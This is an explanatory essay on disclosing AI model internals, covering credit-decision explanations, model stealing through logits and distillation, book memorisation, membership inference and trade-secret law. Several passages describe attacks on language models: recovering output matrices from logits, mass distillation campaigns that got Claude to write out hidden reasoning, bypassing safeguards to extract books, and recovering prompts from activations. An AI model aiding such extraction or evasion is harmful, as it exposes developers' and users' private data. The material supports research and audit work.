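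Those researchers had trained their models to conceal something, which a lender would have no obvious reason to do. But a model's decisions can also be influenced in ways nobody planned. In the credit test by Cyberey and colleagues, for example, Llama 3.1 8B was slightly harsher on applicants with strongly male names. If the same model wrote a rejection letter to a man, the letter might discuss his debts accurately and at length without mentioning any effect his name had on the decision.

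Asking a model to show its reasoning step by step may help less as models improve, because newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can do more reasoning without writing it down.

A better test is to change the suspected influence and run the application again. If the rejected man's application succeeds under a woman's name, that result is a counterfactual explanation that doesn't depend on anything the model writes about itself. A language model may give different answers to the same input, so the tester would need to run each version several times. Such a small difference changes few individual decisions, so testing one applicant's file would often reveal nothing, and finding the pattern would take many files.

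### Checking the explanation for the person

Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can query the model to check the company's explanation on the person's behalf does not need that explanation. They say the examiner should instead test the model's decisions directly, for example by comparing how it treats different groups.

That is good advice for a regulator who wants to know whether a model discriminates. It does not help the refused applicant, who still needs a short statement about one case. A counterfactual is also unusually easy to check. For the applicant with two missed payments, an examiner could proceed as follows:

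1. Enter the applicant's real data and confirm that the model returns the refusal, −1.6.
2. Remove the missed payments, change nothing else, and confirm that the model approves with 1.4.
3. Look for other changes that would also reverse the decision, starting with those that the company would prefer not to mention, such as a different postcode.

The first step alone would have revealed the problem in CK's case, where the agency's score and the operator's refusal did not match. The second takes one query, and the third takes more, but a program can run through a few dozen inputs quickly. None of the steps requires the model's weights, but the examiner needs to know that the company has supplied the version of the model that made the decision. The company may have replaced that version by the time anyone complains.

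Attributions are harder to check. An examiner can establish that the company calculated them correctly, but not that income was really the main reason, because the answer depends on the reference group. Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision. This is a reason to ask companies for counterfactuals, which are either true of the model or not, and to let the examiner rather than the company choose which ones the applicant sees.

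Under the CJEU's procedure for trade secrets, the authority or court receives the disputed information, so it could also check whether the company's explanation is selective. At present, the procedure applies only if the company claims a trade secret. A company that sends a selective explanation without claiming one may never face a check unless the applicant already suspects that something is missing.

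Bordt and colleagues also mention a more drastic solution, requiring models simple enough to need no separate explanation. SCHUFA's twelve criteria come close to this. With a published table of points, the company can't choose which explanation to give, and an applicant can work out every counterfactual by hand. But if people respond to the points as they did to the exact rule in the British experiment, applicants may be less inclined to ask whether the points are fair. Answering that question requires records of who repaid their loans, which applicants don't have and can't get from the table.

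## What a competitor gains

A rival lender that received the weights of a large credit-scoring network could start scoring its own customers the same day. It would need only a computer able to run the model, and would not have to understand why the model decides as it does. A refused loan applicant would need help to make any use of the same weights.

A competitor who just wants the model's answers can use the disclosed numbers directly. Anyone with enough hardware can run the model on a given input and get its exact output. An auditor, by contrast, has to turn the numbers into a claim about the model, such as that it treats men more harshly, and then defend that claim.

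A competitor's main cost is the hardware. gpt-oss-120b runs on one 80 GB processor, while Kimi K3 would need at least 19 of them just to hold its weights at the same precision. The competitor can fine-tune the model for a new market, or distil it into a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

A competitor that copies a model's weights gets the current model but still has to work out how to build the next one. The weights don't include the training data, the methods used to train the model, or the experiments that failed.

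### Seven disclosures, ranked

The table ranks disclosures about a single model by how much they help someone copy it. The ranking assumes a public interface supplies reasoning, logits and outputs in bulk, and that a company releases activations and explanations for only a limited set of inputs. The order is a judgement, because the evidence comes from separate experiments. None of these disclosures gives a rival the developer's training data, methods or failed experiments.

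| Disclosure | What a rival can copy | Main cost | What else stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | The whole model, exactly | Hardware to run it | Nothing in the model itself |
| Visible reasoning | Much of the skill at long tasks | Many queries and a training run | The weights |
| Logits | The outputs, with more detail per token; the model's width | Many queries and a training run | Nearly all the weights |
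| Outputs | Skills that show up in the answers | Many queries and a training run | The weights and the reasoning |
| Activations for some inputs | Some details of the design | Storage and analysis | How the model handles other inputs |
| One layer's weights | The width and that layer | Very little | The rest of the model |
| Derived explanations | A simple model's decision rule, but almost nothing of a language model | A few cases | Nearly everything in a large model |

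The amount disclosed can change how disclosures rank by their value to a competitor. A few pages of a model's reasoning rank near the bottom, while nearly complete weights rank near the top because someone with all but one of a model's layers could probably train a replacement for the missing one.

### How logits reveal a model's width

A language model computes its logits, z, by multiplying its output matrix, W, by the final activation vector, h:

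z = W·h

Suppose a toy model has three tokens and a vector of two numbers, h = (a, b), and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The logits are then a, b and a + b. For h = (2, 1) they are 2, 1 and 3, and for h = (−1, 4) they are −1, 4 and 3. An outsider who saw only the logits would notice that the third is always the sum of the first two, and could conclude that the model's vector has two numbers.

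The same limit applies at any size. If Z is a table of logit lists and H is the table of vectors behind them, then Z = W·H and

rank(Z) ≤ d

where d is the length of h, known as the model's hidden width. The rank is how many of the lists are independent, meaning that nobody could produce them by scaling and adding the others. gpt-oss-120b gives 201,088 logits for each token, but its width is 2,880, so no collection of its logits has a rank above 2,880.

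Two teams used this fact on commercial models in early 2024. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024) recovered the entire output matrix of two older OpenAI models, ada (width 1,024) and babbage (width 2,048), for under $20. For gpt-3.5-turbo, which was then much more widely used, they found the exact width for under $200 and estimated that recovering the whole matrix would cost less than $2,000. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, 2024) independently estimated that model's width at about 4,096.

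Carlini and colleagues first tried the method on six open models, whose widths they could check. For five of the models, their estimate was within one of the true width. For GPT-2 small, they got 757 instead of 768, and found that the model in effect uses only 757 of its dimensions.

The recovered matrix is W·G, where W is the original and G is an unknown matrix that mixes its columns. Applying the inverse of G to h cancels the mixing and leaves the logits unchanged, so a competitor can't determine G from the logits. This is another of the symmetries that let two different sets of weights compute the same thing.

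A competitor gains little. The width is a clue to a model's total size, but nobody can run a model from only its last layer, the output matrix, which holds about half a percent of the weights in gpt-oss-120b. Carlini and colleagues stressed that it was surprising to be able to extract any weights at all from a commercial model. They warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the method harder or more expensive.

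Finlayson and colleagues suggested that companies might prefer to leave the leak unfixed. The set of logit lists that a model can produce works as a signature, which changes when the weights change. Customers can use it to check which model a company is serving and whether the company has replaced it without notice. Closing the leak to competitors makes such checks harder, both for customers and for an examiner who needs to know that a lender has supplied the right version of its model.

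The token probabilities that help auditors can also help a competitor copy part of a model. Sun and colleagues found poisoned tasks in their audit using only the probabilities of the five most likely tokens. In 2024, customers could recover a model's last layer from interfaces that returned only five probabilities, if they could also adjust the scores of chosen tokens. A developer who gives an auditor such probabilities should consider which other settings the auditor can change.

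Logits can also expose the input, which may include a company's hidden instructions. *What do your logits know?* (2026) tested whether probes could recover input details that the user had not asked about. The probes recovered about as much from the 66 to 82 highest logits of the last layer as from the top two logits of every layer, and more from the activations of the best layer. Even with only the 20 highest logits, they did better than chance.

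### Explanations of small models

Explanations can reveal a simple model almost completely. In the invented lender's ReLU network, a gradient-based attribution for the refused applicant would give 0.5 for income, −0.4 for debts and 0.3 for years in the job, which are three of the network's six constants. For the applicant with low income, high debts and eight years in the job, the same method would give 0, 0 and 0.3, which suggests that income and debts feed into a single unit that has switched off.

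Carlini and colleagues cite a 2019 proof that gradients are enough to reconstruct a two-layer ReLU network almost bit for bit. They explain why nobody can copy a commercial language model this way. Its inputs are separate tokens that an outsider can't change by tiny amounts, it has parts, such as attention, that these methods can't handle, and it is far larger than any network that researchers have copied.

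Counterfactuals can leak a simple rule as well. The second invented lender, which scored applicants on income and missed payments, might tell someone with two missed payments that an income of €50,000 would have been enough, and someone with one missed payment that €31,250 would have been enough. A rival who saw both letters and knew that the lender used a straight-line formula could work out the entire approval rule. Subtracting the two figures shows that each missed payment raises the required income by €18,750, so someone with no missed payments needs €12,500.

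The rival still would not know whether the rule is any good, because judging that requires the lender's repayment records. SCHUFA's decision to publish the points in its new score suggests a credit agency can do business without keeping its rule secret.

### Learning from outputs and reasoning

To distil a model that it can only query, a competitor collects the answers of this "teacher" and trains a "student" to find the same answers likely. For each token of the teacher's text, training tries to reduce

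−log q(y)

where q(y) is the probability that the student gave to the token y that the teacher wrote. If the rival also has the teacher's logits, it can convert them to probabilities p and reduce

−Σ p(i)·log q(i)

over every possible token i. Suppose the teacher gives "approve" a probability of 0.6, "refer" 0.3 and "refuse" 0.1. A single answer shows the rival only one of these words, while the logits show all three probabilities at once.

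Much distillation is legitimate. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that Black Forest Labs distilled its own premium image model into smaller open-weight versions, and that OpenAI sells tools for customers to distil with permission. The dispute is about rivals who distil without permission and on a very large scale.

In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, the company attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. They had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The counts in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, are much higher:

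| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The most sought-after material was the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Developers usually show customers only a summary of it. According to Anthropic, Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning in the reply, and one unnamed lab tested different techniques in more than twelve thousand requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a similar effort, begun in early July, against its own models. The operators got the model to reproduce the stored reasoning without breaking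 the encryption on it.

To test how much a student model gains from seeing the exact reasoning, OpenAI trained one copy on full reasoning and another on summaries and final answers, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). The first generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, adds that the advantage held after a little reinforcement learning, in which the student practises tasks and learns from the results. He also reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra.

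Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that reinforcement learning can make up for the missing reasoning. Students trained on data that is easy to get from ordinary interfaces, and then with reinforcement learning, improved their reasoning as much as they did with the full hidden text. This result may be compatible with OpenAI's, since OpenAI used only light reinforcement learning and tested a narrower set of skills. If so, hiding the reasoning mainly increases the computing power a rival needs for further training.

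Computing power limits copying in any case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, writes that a student model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the rival obtains and partly on the computing power available for training. Anthropic likewise argued in February that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips.

Nobody has published a good measure of how much the companies gained from the campaigns. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can bring "significant uplift" with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but gave no figure. In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further and called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. They dismissed DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million as misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data, but their account of DeepSeek doesn't estimate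 that cost. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also notes that the disclosures don't quantify how much China's AI sector owes to distillation.

China's commerce ministry said that the US government's accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI linked part of the distillation campaign against it to people associated with Moonshot, but offered no hard evidence. Anthropic's attributions are more detailed, but they rest on account data that outsiders can't examine.

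Defences against distillation also affect auditors and customers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. Anthropic looks for large numbers of repetitive prompts about a narrow subject, but an auditor searching for a hidden behaviour could also send prompts like these. The US agencies advise companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. If a company mistook an auditor for a distiller, the auditor would then be testing something other than the model customers use. O'Shei objects to hiding the reasoning at all, because customers pay for it and it is often where they first see that an automated process is going wrong.

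### Whether activations would add anything

The campaigns that OpenAI and Anthropic describe collected text, so they don't show what a rival could do with activations. In principle, activations would help, because a rival with the last layer's vector and the output matrix could compute every logit. A rival could also train a student model to match the teacher's earlier layers, not only its text.

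A rival faces two practical obstacles. First, the layers of two models rarely correspond. A vector of 2,880 numbers from gpt-oss-120b does not fit a student model whose layers use 7,168, and the positions in the vector have no fixed meaning, so the rival would have to train a conversion between the two models' vectors.

Activations also take up far more space than text. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges had been 1,000 tokens long and had come from a model like gpt-oss-120b, the activations would fill about 30 petabytes, while the text would fit in less than one terabyte.

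Auditing a model takes much less data than copying it. The activation-reading tools in AuditBench worked from 50 prompts, far too few to train a competing model. A developer worried about copying therefore has better reason to limit how many inputs an auditor may run than to refuse access to activations altogether.

### What happened when companies published their weights

Companies that resist disclosure often argue that rivals would profit from their work without paying for it. OpenAI told US lawmakers in February 2026 that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). An article in Just Security argues that copying without paying for the computing, engineering and safety work weakens the economic basis of US leadership in AI. Open-weight models provide a check on such claims, because their developers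 have already made the largest disclosure in the table.

Outsiders have used published weights without first understanding them. In the projects described above, they adapted one Llama model to finance, trained hidden behaviours into another, and used GPT-6 Astra to improve a small Qwen model at mathematics, all without paying for the original training. These projects support the claim that disclosing a model's full weights transfers most of its value at once.

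Rivals have used open models as well. The US agencies list GPT-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open models from 2025, among the models that Moonshot distilled. Moonshot could download it and read all its reasoning, logits and activations. But according to the same advisory, Moonshot also extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, a closed model, to train Kimi K3. To a leading developer, text from a stronger model may be worth more than the complete weights of a weaker one. The ranking in the table therefore applies only within a single model.

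Meta, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and Moonshot have all chosen to publish weights, which weakens the companies' case because they must have expected to gain more than they lost. But companies choose which models to release. OpenAI published gpt-oss and kept GPT-6 Astra closed, and Black Forest Labs published the weights of smaller versions of its premium model. Publishing these models is poor evidence that losing their best ones would do no harm.

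Some developers already publish basic figures about their models, which suggests that small disclosures do little damage. OpenAI's model card gives the width and number of layers of gpt-oss-120b, and Moonshot's does the same for Kimi K3, which was one of the strongest open models when it appeared. A company that wants to keep such figures from an auditor would have to explain why disclosing them would harm it more. Whether they legally count as trade secrets is a separate question.

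Open weights can't show how much harm a forced disclosure would do, because nobody knows how good Kimi K3 would have been without the models Moonshot learned from. Many developers that publish weights still keep their training data private, perhaps because they consider the data more valuable than the weights or worry about what rightsholders would find in it.

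## What internals reveal about training data and other people's text

A language model can memorise passages from its training data, so keeping the data private does not hide all of it. When it does, its weights hold enough information to reproduce those passages, and getting the model to output them is called extraction. A novelist may therefore learn more about the training data from the model than from the summary that EU law requires.

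Activations can expose someone else's text, such as a customer's private question.

### The probability of a passage

To measure memorisation, a researcher gives the model the start of a passage (the prefix) and looks up the probability of each token in the true continuation. The probability of the whole continuation is the product:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Each factor is the probability of one token, given the prefix and the true tokens before it. If all 50 are 0.9, the product is about 0.005, so the exact continuation would appear about once in 190 tries. With factors of 0.99 the product is about 0.6, and with factors of 0.5 it is less than one in a quadrillion. A long passage gets a high probability only if the model gives nearly every token a high probability, which seldom happens with original prose that the model has not memorised.

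A rightsholder with only a chat window sees a few outputs. If the model has a 0.5 percent chance of reproducing a passage, ten tries will miss it 95 percent of the time. The chatbot may also refuse to continue a novel whose text is in its weights. With the logits, a researcher can calculate the probability exactly by running the model once on the whole passage, without generating anything. Experts can also compare that probability between books and models.

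An interface that accepts a passage and returns the token probabilities at each position would be enough for this measurement, even without access to the weights. The studies of books below count only the 40 most likely tokens at each position, so a partial list of probabilities would also work.

### Books in open-weight models

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to 200 books and 14 models. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. The researchers moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and used the first 50 tokens to predict the other 50. The table shows the share of two books' text that falls in continuations reaching a given probability. All three models in the table were trained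 on Books3.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
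| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Richard Kadrey is one of the authors who sued Meta over Llama. His book *Sandman Slim* was in the training data, but the models memorised almost none of it. Most models memorised little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B memorised only about 0.6 percent of passages sampled from Books3, but it memorised nearly all of *1984*. Models of similar size also memorised different amounts of the same book. Llama 3.1 70B memorised about 49 percent of *The Alchemist*, compared with 6 percent for Qwen 2.5 72B and 4 percent for DeepSeek V1 67B.

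The researchers then gave Llama 3.1 70B only "Mr. and Mrs. D", the start of the first *Harry Potter* book, and generated a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages. They intervened only at the ends of chapters, replacing the model's stop signal with the next chapter heading.

The control tests make the results more convincing. Phi 4, which did not train on whole copyrighted books, gave high probabilities only to famous quotations. Llama models gave high probabilities to almost nothing in books published after their training, apart from copyright notices and popular quotes. The figures are probably too low, because longer prefixes often reveal more memorised text. For *Beloved*, the measured share memorised by Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5 percent with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80 percent with 800-token ones.

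Outputs alone can expose a heavily memorised book. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) obtained nearly all of the same *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards, but only 4 percent from GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter. That refusal does not show how much of the book is in GPT-4.1's weights, which the logits could have shown.

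### Near copies and improbable passages

Exact matching misses copies that differ by a space or a comma. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) also counted continuations within five token edits of the original. For Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, this added 1,606 overlapping passages, 1,289 of which had no chance of appearing word for word. Estimating these probabilities from samples can take about 100,000 outputs per passage. The researchers' method instead searches the most likely continuations, which takes about as much computation as generating 20 outputs but requires access to token probabilities.

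It is also hard to decide how high a probability must be to count as evidence. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, compared training text with similar text that the model could not have memorised. They tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, on Wikipedia. The model reproduced ten-token continuations for 7.54 percent of training passages and about 1.84 percent of passages from articles written after its training, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could be ordinary predictability. With 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 percent. A rightsholder who can show only a short matching phrase therefore has weak evidence.

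For books, the researchers used a later book by the same author as the comparison. For example, they paired *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*. They removed quotations from older works, such as Poe's "The Raven", and took the highest remaining probability in the later book as the threshold. For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3 percent of *The Hunger Games*, but almost none of the thriller *Killer Instinct*.

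Only 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* would be likely to appear word for word if each passage were sampled 100,000 times. Someone sending a thousand queries a second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to get a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹. So for much of the book, the logits provide evidence that sampling could not. Each threshold depends on a single comparison book, so its error rate is unknown. But when the researchers made the threshold for *The Da Vinci Code* 100,000 times higher, 55.6 percent of the book still exceeded it.

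### Whether a text was in the training data

*Sandman Slim* shows that a text can be in the training data without being memorised. Membership inference tries to detect such texts from small differences in how a model processes them. Researchers disagree about whether access to the weights makes this easier.

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, argued that the loss on a record is enough. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the record, and for a passage of text it is −log p. Their proof assumes that training produces weights θ with probability

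P(θ | data) ∝ exp(−(1/T) · Σ mᵢ·ℓ(θ, zᵢ))

Here ℓ(θ, zᵢ) is the loss on record i, mᵢ is 1 if that record was in the training data and 0 if not, and T measures how random the training is. A record can affect the weights' probability only through its loss, so nothing else about the weights can help to show whether the record was there. For a given set of other training records, the best estimate that this one was included is

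σ((τ − ℓ)/T + log(λ/(1 − λ)))

where τ is roughly the record's typical loss in models that did not train on it, and λ is the share of candidate records that were in the training data. With T = 1, λ = 0.5, τ = 3 and ℓ = 1, the estimate is σ(2), or 88 percent. If ℓ were also 3, it would stay at 50 percent. In practice τ is hard to estimate, and examiners often train comparison models to do it.

Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, reject the assumption about training. The assumption fits a method that shrinks its steps towards zero and adds carefully chosen noise. Developers normally use stochastic gradient descent, which takes larger steps on small batches of data. With stochastic gradient descent, the probability of the final weights also depends on gradients and on the Hessian, a table of how each gradient changes as each weight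 changes. Computing the gradients and the Hessian requires the weights.

Their proof assumes that the loss curves like a bowl near the final weights, that training has settled there, and that removing one record barely changes the bowl. The table compares their white-box test with LiRA, a leading black-box test, by the share of training records each found when it wrongly flagged 1 percent of non-training records.

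| Training data | LiRA | White-box test |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 4.70% | 13.69% |
| Handwritten digits, odd or even | 2.77% | 2.61% |
| Pictures of clothing | 2.98% | 4.06% |

The white-box test also had access to all the other training records. To see how much that mattered, Suri and colleagues gave a black-box test the same access on a smaller set of shopping records. The black-box test scored 0.737 and the white-box test scored 0.791, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using the weights therefore improved the score. Separately, the white-box test did much worse without the other records.

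The test is therefore unsuitable for a novelist, who has neither the weights nor the rest of the training data. An examiner with all the other records could probably just ask for the missing one. The test is more useful to a developer checking the privacy of its own model, but it may be hard to scale up. The networks tested were tiny, while a full Hessian for gpt-oss-120b would have more than 10²² entries. Approximations avoid storing the full Hessian, but the researchers tried them only on their small networks.

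Two works still disagree on how much access to a model's internals helps membership inference. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) argues that black-box tests are nearly as effective as white-box ones, because the best strategy relies mainly on the loss. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that access to weights, gradients or activations allows stronger inference. The first view is currently a better guide for rightsholders, because the demonstrated advantage of having the weights depends on information that rightsholders don't have.

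Some tests need only text. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) reports one that matched or beat methods using probabilities or hidden states. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) tested GPT-5-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*. On average, they identified 42 percent of the texts that counted as training data and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the others. If one in ten candidate texts had been in the training data, slightly more than half of the flagged texts would be false alarms. The training records would show whether a text was used, but a rightsholder usually needs a court order to inspect them.

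### Recovering a user's text from activations

Search tools often store an embedding of each document, a list of numbers that a model computes to represent its meaning. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris and colleagues turned embeddings back into text. One model guesses the text. A second model compares the guess's embedding with the real one and revises the guess, and can repeat this until the two embeddings are close. According to *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026), the method recovered 92 percent of 32-token texts exactly in its best setting. Morris and colleagues also tried it on personal information in clinical notes.

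An embedding compresses a whole text into one list, while a language model produces a list for every token at every layer. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that under certain conditions, two different prompts never produce the same final activations:

s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

Here s and s′ are prompts, θ is the weights, and r is the last layer's vector at the last token. The proof relies on the network being a smooth function of its weights. For any two different prompts, the weights that make their vectors equal form a set with zero volume. Random starting weights fall outside this set with probability 1, and ordinary training never moves them into it.

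The proof does not cover networks whose activation functions have sharp corners, such as ReLU, or networks whose weights are rounded to a few bits. Someone could also force a collision by giving two tokens identical weights. Real models round all their numbers, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, but the researchers made billions of comparisons on six models and found no collisions.

They also wrote a program that recovers the prompt. It needs the model's weights and the stored vectors for every position in one layer:

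1. Try possible first tokens until one produces the first stored vector.
2. Keep that token and try possible second tokens until one produces the second vector.
3. Continue to the end of the prompt.

The program can recover the prompt one token at a time because each vector depends only on its own token and earlier ones. For a 1,000-token prompt and gpt-oss-120b's vocabulary, it would make at most about 200 million checks. Using gradients to choose which tokens to try first usually makes the search faster. The prompt can in principle be recovered from the last vector alone, but Nikolaou and colleagues left an efficient method to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise describes a problem with one correct answer that is hard to compute.

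Anyone who has a model's weights can recover the exact prompt from activations that look like meaningless numbers. A company that discloses a log of its customers' activations may therefore be disclosing their conversations. Deleting the vectors for a customer's name would not reliably remove the name, because the vectors for later tokens also depend on it. An auditor who needs activations but not real conversations can avoid the problem by supplying test prompts.

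Logits can also expose the input, as the probing experiments above showed. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to a model's full output probabilities and notes that researchers can often recover the input from those probabilities in practice.

### Whether a model is personal data

The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, so a log that reveals a customer's prompts will often be personal data. Whether a model's weights are personal data is less clear. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, addressed the question in Opinion 28/2024. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025) reports the board's view that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Whether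 it counts as anonymous depends on the model and on how likely it is that someone could obtain personal data from it, including through ordinary queries.

The data protection authorities of Hamburg and Denmark had argued that language models contain no personal data because training turns text into abstract mathematical representations. The Danish authority compared a model to a statistical report. Nolte and colleagues reply that the format is irrelevant, because a JPEG file can be personal data even though nobody can recognise a face in its raw bytes.

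The experiments on books support that reply for memorised text, since abstract numbers can evidently reproduce a novel. They also show that most training text isn't memorised to that degree, which favours the EDPB's case-by-case approach over a single rule for all models.

What outsiders can learn also depends on the kind of access they have. A model might almost never state someone's identity number when asked, yet assign the correct number a higher probability than the alternatives. Sablayrolles and colleagues describe earlier work that estimated a secret in a text dataset by comparing the probabilities of "My SSN is X" for different values of X. Someone with access to the logits can make this comparison, but chat users usually can't.

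If a model is personal data, storing, sharing or downloading it counts as processing and requires a legal basis. People could also ask for their data to be corrected or erased, which is difficult when no single weight holds it. KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Disclosure* that memorisation already needs a legal justification, but that the harm grows as the information becomes easier to obtain or moves into a new setting.

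### Whether weights contain copies

Two courts considered a similar question under copyright law in November 2025. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a case about song lyrics, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, the German music rights society. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the court found that both the model's outputs and the text memorised in its weights can be infringing copies. The case was under appeal in January 2026.

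In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy", because it did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. Getty had argued that making the model would have infringed copyright if Stability had trained it in the UK. In December 2025, the court gave Getty permission to appeal.

The rulings conflict less than they appear to. The Munich court had lyrics that the chatbot reproduced in response to simple prompts, while the London court found that the model before it contained no copies. Neither ruling therefore settles how to treat a model such as Llama 3.1 70B, which holds nearly all of one novel and almost nothing of another. A court would need measurements of how much of the particular work the particular model holds.

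In the United States, two courts have held that training a language model can be fair use, a limited right to use protected work without permission. Both noted that the authors who sued had not shown convincingly that the models could output copies of their books. Measurements from logits could provide that evidence for some authors. But Cooper and colleagues argue that the differences between books make class actions, in which many authors sue together, poorly suited to claims about memorisation.

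The researchers also point out that if a court treats a model as a copy, each download of its weights could count as distributing every book the model has memorised. They conservatively estimate that Llama 3.1 70B has been downloaded a million times. A developer that kept its weights on its own servers would face less risk, although the researchers see no good policy reason to treat open models more harshly than closed ones.

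## Trade-secret disputes and what inspection found

Companies that do not want outsiders to examine their software often argue that it is a trade secret. Courts dealt with this argument long before chatbots existed, in cases about risk scores, breath tests and DNA programs. In some of these cases, experts eventually read the code, so we can compare their findings with what testing had already shown.

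### What counts as a trade secret

The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive protects information that meets three conditions. It must be secret, meaning that people who work with such information don't generally know it and can't easily get it. It must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. California law and the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act set much the same conditions, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). Federal courts in California also expect a company to describe its secret precisely enough to distinguish it from general knowledge in the field.

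Even a genuine secret has limited protection. In both the EU and the US, a competitor is allowed to work it out by studying or testing a product it obtained lawfully. A company that sues must show that the other side got the secret improperly. Elon Musk's xAI failed to show this when it accused OpenAI of poaching its employees and encouraging them to steal source code. In June 2026, the judge dismissed the suit for the second time, holding that asking new employees about their past work is not encouraging theft (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026)).

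Neither the directive nor the federal act mentions a model's weights. The table shows how their conditions would probably apply to four kinds of material.

| Material | The claim is strong if | The claim is weak if |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer keeps the file on its own servers and restricts who can open it | The developer has published the file, or the model is a short formula that customers can work out |
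| Architecture | The developer has an unpublished design that rivals lack | The design is standard, or a few queries reveal it |
| Source code | The code contains methods that rivals don't know | The code follows published methods |
| Derived explanations | The developer keeps a large collection for its own use | The developer has sent the explanation to a customer without conditions |

The weights of a closed model best meet the trade-secret test because they are expensive to produce and useful to anyone who can run them. Claims that a model's architecture is secret vary more in strength. After Carlini and colleagues cheaply worked out the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, OpenAI could hardly have claimed it as a secret. OpenAI would have a better claim to secrecy for the widths of later models because it has changed its interface.

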